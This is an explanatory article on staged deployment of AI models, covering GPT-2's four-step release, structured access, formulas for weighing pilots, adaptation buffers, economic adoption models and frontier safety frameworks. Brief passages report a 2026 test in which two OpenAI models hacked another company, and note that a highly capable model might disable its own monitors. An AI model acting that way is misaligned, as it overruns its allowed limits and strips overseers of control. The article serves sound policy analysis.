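# Staged Deployment of AI Systems and the Order of Safety Controls

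## What is introduced in stages, and how the practice began

Staged deployment means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps. The developer lets a small group use the model, watches what happens, fixes what it can, and then gives more people access or allows more kinds of use. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that the research company OpenAI released in four stages during 2019. Today the practice mostly applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

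A *stage* is a period defined by who can use a model and for what. A *gate* is a decision point between two stages, with conditions the model must meet before it moves on. *Exposure* is how many people, systems and tasks the model can affect at a given stage. It depends on more than the number of users, because fifty engineers who let a model run commands on their company's servers expose systems that a million people using a chat window do not.

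### Widening access and strengthening controls

Developers and regulators use the language of stages both for widening access to a model in steps and for adding stronger controls as models become more capable, whoever is using them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes both in one report on safeguards. The report lists staged deployment as a way to control access, alongside user verification and tiered permissions. It separately describes a process in which the developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold (a described level of dangerous ability) and, if so, adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk before going on.

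A single launch often stages both access and safeguards, so the two are easy to confuse. A developer that widens access slowly without adding safeguards has only postponed full exposure. If it builds strong safeguards but opens the model to everybody on the first day, it will discover their defects at full scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists gradual access as one example of a safety measure. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer starts with registered users of a programming interface and widens access after successful monitoring.

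The usual order has five stages. During training, only the people building the model run it. During internal use, also called internal deployment, the company's other staff can use it too. A limited release gives access to selected outside users, and general availability extends it to any customer who accepts the terms of use. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can then download them, and the developer cannot take them back.

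A model need not pass through all five. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, says that staff at the AI company Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Anthropic then gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported a wider release of that class of model on 9 June 2026. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a checklist from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, recommends a similar progression from small-scale development and testing inside the company to limited experimental deployment and then full deployment. The checklist also calls this "an emerging and less-explored guardrail", which suggests that there was not yet much evidence for the recommendation.

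Five kinds of control recur along the way:

- Testing measures what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold.
- An audit has someone other than the team responsible check the developer's claims.
- Monitoring tracks how people and other systems use the model once they have access.
- Escalation passes a warning to people or systems with more authority, on a set time limit.
- Shutdown stops the model from running, for one task, one group of users or everywhere.

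These controls depend on one another. Monitoring achieves little if its alarms never reach anyone who can stop the model.

Drug developers also begin with small groups and move to larger ones, but unlike patients in a trial, some users of an AI model may secretly be trying to harm other people with it. Software companies send an update to a small share of users and reverse it if errors rise. This method is better at finding common faults than rare, deliberate misuse, and a developer cannot take back a model that somebody has already downloaded.

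### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and published only a much smaller version.

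In its February post, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and promised further public discussion in six months, but it did not set out a series of releases. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it revised that decision. OpenAI defined the term at the time as "the gradual release of a family of models over time".

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published at the same time |
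|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Announcement and technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, stronger detector |

OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models (117, 345 and 762 million). Some press coverage mocked the last step, including The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

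OpenAI reasoned that larger models produce better text, so a smaller version should carry less risk, and how people used it could inform the decision about the next size up. Unlike in most later staged deployments, anyone could use each version of GPT-2 from the day it was released. OpenAI was therefore limiting the capability of the model at each stage, and had no way to limit the number of users after release.

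OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger models through agreements with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after the model has been trained further on a specialised subject. The template agreement limited each partner to approved uses and required a progress report every four weeks. Partners also had to submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds.

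The Cornell results were the most directly relevant to the release decisions. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious, but it released the 774 million version in the same post. When it released the full model, OpenAI cited credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355 million version, 6.72 for the 774 million version and 6.91 for the full model. It gave the small size of the last increase as a reason to publish.

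That argument compares each version only with the one already public, a weakness that applies to any staged release. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774 million version, but 0.84 points higher than the 355 million version. A developer that always compares a new version with the previous one can make a large total increase through steps that each look small.

Other findings were more worrying. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but the company thought a usable detector would need to reach 99.9% or more. If errors fall equally on human and machine text, a detector with 95% accuracy wrongly flags 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 1,000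 at 99.9%.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's own account of the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible attackers into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded organisations such as state-sponsored groups. They found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no clear sign of anyone carrying it out. They acknowledged that this method would miss states and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums. They concluded that staging had mainly affected the first two groups.

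The lessons OpenAI drew from releasing GPT-2 in stages were largely about organisation. It had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and wanted agreed frameworks for doing so. Negotiating separately with every research partner took too long, so it suggested vetting a partner once for access to several models, but warned that each additional partner made a leak more likely. It had also been largely unable to find out how far other laboratories had got in copying GPT-2, although the value of holding a model back depends on whether somebody else is about to publish a similar one.

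By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. By November larger models than GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. In May it had listed factors it weighed, such as ease of use and the likelihood of replication, but it set no threshold for any of them. GPT-2's release thus had stages with studies between them but no gate in the strict sense, because nobody outside OpenAI could have said in advance which result would stop the next release.

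The absence of visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented harm, because a harmless model would have produced the same record. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, came to doubt that it did. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that the predicted misuses did arrive, but mostly years later and with much better systems, and he suspected that the slow release had provoked some of the replications. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but might be valuable as a precedent. Huyen's view seems about right, since the research partnerships produced findings that OpenAI could not have had in February, but it remains unproven that the nine-month delay prevented harm.

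*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommended audits during a staged release, with a neutral board rather than the developer deciding who receives early access. An auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

### From publishing models to lending them out

In 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. It kept the model on its own servers and let approved customers send it text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. Under structured access, people can use a model as a tool without obtaining the information they would need to copy or alter it.

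Shevlane starts from the premise that publishing selected parts of a model does not separate its good uses from its bad ones. A medical record can be split into facts to share and facts to keep private, but a model's parameters serve both kinds of use. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code it needed to produce text, which made it unusable except to people who found a substitute online, who could then use it without restriction. Shevlane saw a similar defect in the smaller versions of GPT-2, which were worse at harmless writing as well as at fake news, and therefore classed the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

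Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a filter on the output, or part of the procedures around it. A developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who plan such a service. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing these limits, for example by retraining the model. They are hard to enforce when the model runs on the user's own computer and much easier when it stays on the developer's servers. Even then, a customer might train an imitation on the model's answers, which is one reason to cap the number of queries.

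The important change for staging is that the developer can restrict access as well as expand it, whereas every release of GPT-2 was final. The developer can admit ten customers, then a thousand, raise or lower their quotas, forbid a use that turns out badly, and cut off an individual account, all without changing the model.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane replied that giving everybody a copy of a technology lets them all use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This reply answers the objection only where such a body exists and the developer has to obey it.

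### Solaiman's scale of release

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later moved to the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access, ranging from secrecy to full publication.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
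| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's own programs, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model, but not all the components behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the system and the less control the developer has over risk. Solaiman argued that systems must be audited both before and after release, since some effects appear only in use. At several of these levels, the developer can also choose whether to open access to the public or restrict it to selected users. Restriction works best on hosted systems, where the developer can revoke access, because recipients of a downloadable model can pass it on.

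Gradual release does not fit well on the scale because it describes movement between the other levels. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for instance, went from hosted to API access after seven months. Developers can also lose control of this movement. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the parameters later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

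Researchers still use Solaiman's categories for deployment decisions, as in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They have also begun to look for options between an API and a download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses splitting a model between the user's device and a server, which would let a developer widen access without releasing the whole model. It also considers locking a model to particular hardware, but leaves open whether that could work as a stage.

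## Reasons for putting controls before release, and the case against waiting

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can widen access as slowly as it likes. But every week it waits, people who would have used the model for software, research or study do without it, and the developer loses income. Whether staging makes sense depends on what the delay achieves.

Putting controls in place before release helps most when the harm would be permanent. A developer can switch off a faulty model, but that does not recover stolen medical records. Dependence can be permanent too. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots once pupils rely on them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

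Limited exposure also reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000. In 50,000 conversations it will appear about five times, which may be enough for an attentive developer to notice. After a full release, 50 million conversations might take place before anyone acted, with about 5,000 failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a few staff used a new model under monitoring, and it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from the failures, and then restored limited access.

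A delay can also give people outside the company time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help criminals attack. They can use that time even if the developer finds nothing wrong with the model.

### A test for whether a pilot is worth the delay

A short calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and the flaw causes harm *L* if everybody has access. Full release brings benefits worth *b* per week. Before full release, the developer can run a pilot, a period of limited use intended to find faults. The pilot lasts *t* weeks at a fraction *f* of full exposure and reveals the flaw, if there is one, with probability *d*.

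- If the pilot reveals the flaw, the developer repairs it before widening access. The flaw then costs *f·L* instead of *L*. This happens with probability *p·d*, so the expected saving is *p·d·(1−f)·L*.
- During the pilot, users receive benefits of only *f·b* per week. Over *t* weeks the delay costs *(1−f)·b·t*.

The pilot pays when the saving exceeds the cost. Both contain the factor *1−f*, which cancels, leaving:

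**p·d·L > b·t**

Take a 2% chance of a flaw, a 50% chance that the pilot reveals it, a loss of 1,000 and a benefit of 1 per week. The left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, so a pilot of up to ten weeks is worth running. A loss of 1,000 here means 1,000 weeks of benefits, or about 19 years' worth. The answer is sensitive to every input:

| Case (b = 1) | p | d | L | Longest worthwhile pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
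| Starting example | 2% | 50% | 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| Pilot rarely finds the flaw | 2% | 10% | 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| Flaw is less likely | 0.5% | 50% | 1,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| Flaw does less damage | 2% | 50% | 100 | 1 week |
| Flaw does more damage | 2% | 50% | 10,000 | 100 weeks |

Ten weeks is the break-even point, but the best length is usually shorter because pilots tend to find the obvious faults early. Suppose the chance of finding the flaw is 50% after four weeks, 75% after eight and 87.5% after twelve. Leaving out the common factor *1−f*, the net gain is 6 after four weeks, 7 after eight and 5.5 after twelve. The developer should continue only while another week raises the chance of detection by more than *b/(p·L)*. In this example that threshold is five percentage points, so the pilot ends after about seven weeks.

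The cancelling of *f* does not mean that the size of a pilot is unimportant. A larger pilot usually finds more, so *d* depends on *f*, and choosing the size is a separate problem. The calculation also makes these assumptions:

- Damage grows in proportion to exposure.
- The developer can repair the flaw at once and at no cost, and never mistakes a sound model for a faulty one.
- *L* counts only the damage that remains after the developer has reacted to problems following full release. A developer that can withdraw a model quickly therefore has a smaller *L* and less reason to wait.
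- People lose the delayed benefits for good, although some of them could use the model just as well a month later.
- A 2% chance of losing 1,000 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 20. Anyone who especially fears very large losses will want a longer pilot.
- No other developer releases a model with the same flaw in the meantime.

Nobody knows *p* or *L* with any precision for a new frontier model, but people who disagree about a launch date can still use the formula to identify which number they disagree about.

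### Where the test breaks

Some harms do not appear in a pilot of any practical length. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) separates the direct effects of AI from those that arise when many people change their behaviour in response to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term but have broader effects on behaviour once everyone uses it. Generative AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over the longer term it gives them new ways to learn. For harms like these, *d* is close to zero, and so is the number of weeks the formula allows.

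A pilot can also miss misuse because vetted partners who want to test their own networks are unlikely to show how a criminal would use the model. A month without incidents among trustworthy users is therefore weak evidence about what the public will do, so the developer needs testers who deliberately attack the model.

The formula also fails when one user can cause the whole loss. Suppose a flaw would let any malicious user cause it, and one user in 100,000 would try. A release to a million people would include about ten such users, so harm is almost certain. A pilot with 100,000 people has a tenth of the exposure but, if users behave independently, a 63% chance of including at least one. The longest worthwhile pilot therefore falls from ten weeks to about four. With 1,000 users, the chance is about 1% even if vetting screens out no malicious users. For this kind of harm, the developer should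 have its safeguards working before any outsider gets access, because the pilot might reveal the flaw only after someone has used it to cause the loss.

Rivals can also make a delay less useful. If there is a 60% chance that another company will soon release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents the loss only in the remaining 40% of cases, and the justified delay falls from ten weeks to four. This matters mainly for misuse, because a rival's launch doesn't spread a fault specific to one model, such as a tendency to delete users' files. Competition also changes *b*. The public loses less from a delay if it can use the rival's model, but the developer loses more because its customers leave. A company under competitive pressure may therefore cut a pilot short even though the delay now does the public less harm.

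### Adaptation buffers

If other developers will reach the same capability, a delay has lasting value only if somebody uses the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, the period between when the first frontier models gain a dangerous capability and when models with that capability become widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

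Toner was replying to proposals for keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Although the cost of training the most capable model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of capability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil were enough to put anyone with a large plot of land under scrutiny. Each year, controls on a fixed level of capability would have to become more invasive, and they would work less well.

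Toner mostly suggests using the time for ordinary public projects. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and software companies could build defensive tools with the best available models before attackers have equivalent models. Toner's suggestions for defending against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Toner presents these as rough ideas and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

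The calculation can include the value of such preparation. Suppose criminals would do expected damage of 50 with a newly released model, and defenders can remove 4% of the remaining danger each week. The first week of waiting prevents expected damage of 2 and loses at most 1. After 17 weeks, the remaining danger has halved, and another week of waiting would prevent less than 1. In this example, waiting reduces the expected damage only if defenders use the time to prepare.

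Developers can lengthen a buffer at either end. They can delay wide availability, for example by keeping frontier models private for a time. They can also identify a capability earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, which Toner praises. A developer should therefore warn defenders as soon as its tests show a dangerous capability, since any time before they are told is wasted.

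Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. They therefore wanted society to adapt to AI as well as limit its spread.

Toner acknowledges limits to this strategy. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years and leave too little time to respond to any of them. New techniques could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. The argument concerns people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against systems that escape human control.

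### What the economic models assume

Economists have formally modeled the choice between adopting AI quickly and waiting. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns of harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. A planner who wants the best outcome for society should let a sector adopt when:

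**gain from using the technology now > μ·λ·η·(loss if the sector cannot switch back)**

Here *μ* is the current estimated probability that the technology will cause a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would occur, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure it is safe.

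In their worked example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and the disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these numbers, 20 years without a disaster lower its estimated chance from 20% to about 8%. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

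In this model, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed its output. Damage grows with capability, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so the loss from a short delay is smaller in comparison. When the damage would be less than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

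The most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They also write that early use might add to the risk or teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their example covers the whole economy over decades, so it does not give a waiting period for a single AI model.

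Gans changed the assumption about learning and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of society that adopts AI. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with lab learning, in which evidence arrives without any public use. The table shows the effect on adoption in the first period, compared with a world where nobody learns anything. An optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harms even before learning more.

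| How people learn | If society can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists wait, pessimists may adopt sooner |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists wait, pessimists do not change |

Suppose the damage per period would be four times the benefit, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people can learn by doing and reverse course, the limit under Gans's payoffs rises to about 39%, because society stops after one bad period if the harm is real and keeps benefiting if it is not.

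When adoption is reversible, the best choice in this model is to adopt fully or not at all, without a pilot, because a tenth of the users provide only a tenth of the chance of discovery. With *d* = 10% and everything else unchanged, the earlier test allows a pilot of only two weeks. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, Gans (2024) nevertheless recommended small experiments over a pause in development, to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

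*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that small tests are more informative per user than large ones. In its model, the chance that a test on *n* users produces information is *(n/κ)^α*, where *κ* is the number needed for certainty and *α* is less than 1. If *α* is 0.5 and certainty requires the whole population, a test on 10% of people has a 32% chance of producing information. The earlier formula then allows a pilot of about six weeks instead of two. All three papers are theoretical, and much of the disagreement over pilots is about how this chance rises with the number of users, which only data from actual releases could settle.

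Guerreiro and colleagues also ask who should decide on the pilot. A developer bears only part of the damage its model causes. In the earlier example, a company that expected to pay for a fifth of the loss would find a two-week pilot worthwhile, although society would want one of up to ten weeks. Making companies liable for all the harm they cause would close the gap if everybody agreed about the risk. It would not close the gap if developers were more optimistic than everyone else, because they would expect to pay little, or if the law capped what they could lose.

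A regulator could set a pre-release tax correctly only if it knew how dangerous each developer privately believes its model to be, and developers would misstate their beliefs to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two stages. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the model to a set number of users. If it limits the model, it then reviews the results of that trial and either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The researchers cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real trial of this kind.

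Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a different conclusion in 2023, in a version with the same title. They found that mandatory testing or approval was not enough and recommended combining testing with liability. The newer result depends on the regulator's judgment, because the economic model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs about risk. An overcautious regulator would keep useful AI systems off the market, and by that measure the outcome would still be a success. The economic model also has only one developer, so it leaves out competition, and its two-stage procedure works only when the developer can still withdraw the AI system. If release is irreversible, as it roughly is with open weights, the regulator can only allow or forbid it.

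### The case for frequent releases

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models early and often, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. During a gradual transition, people and governments could adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low.

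OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted this view with the one behind the company's caution over GPT-2. If AGI arrives as a sudden leap, developers can only practise for it, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. If progress is continuous, the best preparation for the next system is experience with the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", as OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's *Our principles* extended the idea to society as a whole, which has to understand and absorb each new level of capability.

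This is a serious argument against holding models back for years, since the public would then get several generations of progress at once, but a weaker one against a short pilot for each model. If a company finishes a new model every two months and tests each one for eight weeks, the public receives every model eight weeks late, but the steps between models stay the same size. The steps grow only if the company skips releases or keeps lengthening the delay. OpenAI's example from July 2026 also concerns limited use by its staff, so it supports widening access carefully better than immediate general availability.

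OpenAI accepts limits on the policy. It has written that future models may need trusted users or restricted settings, and in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. People still disagree about how much evidence of danger should delay a launch. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the report on GPT-2 and later left OpenAI, thought the company required too much. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), he complained that its reasoning favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a serious flaw, which is far from incontrovertible evidence, justifies a pilot of up to ten weeks.

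Sceptics of staging also doubt that small improvements need to be introduced gradually. If a new model can do little that existing public models cannot, releasing it to everyone adds little risk. And if a developer already tests thoroughly, has safeguards that are hard to bypass and monitors misuse well, a limited release may add almost no protection.

The first point is often right, and it fits the formula, in which a small *p* or *L* justifies only a short pilot. The developer still has to show that the improvement is small for the dangerous tasks in particular, because a modest average gain may include the last missing step in a cyberattack. The second point depends on how good the other controls are. A company whose tests miss important failures has more to learn from a pilot, and OpenAI's tests missed some in 2026.

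### Who gets the model first

Staging gives some people a powerful tool before others. The selected companies can use it to improve their products or find weaknesses in competitors' software. A government that influences the selection gains a lead over its citizens and other countries. The formula doesn't account for this because *b* is the sum of all benefits, regardless of who receives them.

OpenAI has both argued for wide access and restricted it. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to give everyone access and to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Less than three months later, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), the company first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, after pressure from the Trump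 administration. OpenAI released the model to the public after the government gave its go-ahead.

The complaint is strongest when the restriction has no end date or the people choosing the users have something to gain. It is weaker when the alternative is more internal testing, which gives only the developer access to the model. A limited release gives some outsiders access too, possibly including maintainers of widely used software and other defenders with little money. A developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing its selection criteria and setting a date for wider access that it may postpone only for a stated reason.

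Supporters of open weights object to more than a few weeks' delay. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, presents such models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule, and accuses the leading AI companies of trying to stop a technology that would empower the public. Activists who fear their own government have good reason to distrust a service that can identify them or cut them off, and expanding a limited release does not solve that problem. The case for a pilot or an adaptation buffer supports keeping weights private only while there is still something to learn or repair. A developer that never intends to publish them needs a different argument, such as evidence that defenders could not catch up with the danger.

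## Deciding in advance which controls each capability level requires

The case for delaying a launch rests on estimates of how likely a model is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. A developer usually makes those estimates about a model it has just spent heavily to build, with a launch date close. An if-then commitment lets the developer make part of the decision earlier, under less pressure. The developer specifies a dangerous ability, the safeguards it requires, and the stage by which they must exist. For example, if a model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, then filters that block such help must work before any customer gets access.

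Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, that other companies would copy the idea, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic.

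Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

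### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in December 2023. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify, and each has two capability levels.

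| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Meets either of the two conditions described below |
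| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model meets the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also meets the level if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

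The High and Critical levels differ in when safeguards are required. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities, and it must protect the model from theft during development. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company, because such a model might disable the systems that monitor it. At Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

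The decision goes through several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, set beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the results. It can rule that the model has crossed the threshold or has not, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial.
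3. If the model has crossed it, staff list each way the harm could come about, the safeguard against it, and the evidence that the safeguard works.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

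OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", so the framework specifies in advance what triggers the process but not how much protection is enough.

This mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime, and it now judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

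The 2025 framework contains no safeguard standard for Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, after the warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the revision as future work. The trigger had worked as planned, but OpenAI already had the model while it was defining the required response.

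There was also a dispute about whether the trigger should have applied sooner. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, hacked another company during a test. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that safety experts thought the two models might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. The definition of that level depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", so both readings are possible, and the company that wants to launch the model chooses between them.

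OpenAI has since extended the approach to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. A separate document covers legal duties, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

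### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels where OpenAI uses High and Critical. The third version, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, models that might undermine human control, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its tracked areas in 2025 and handles it through its usage rules.

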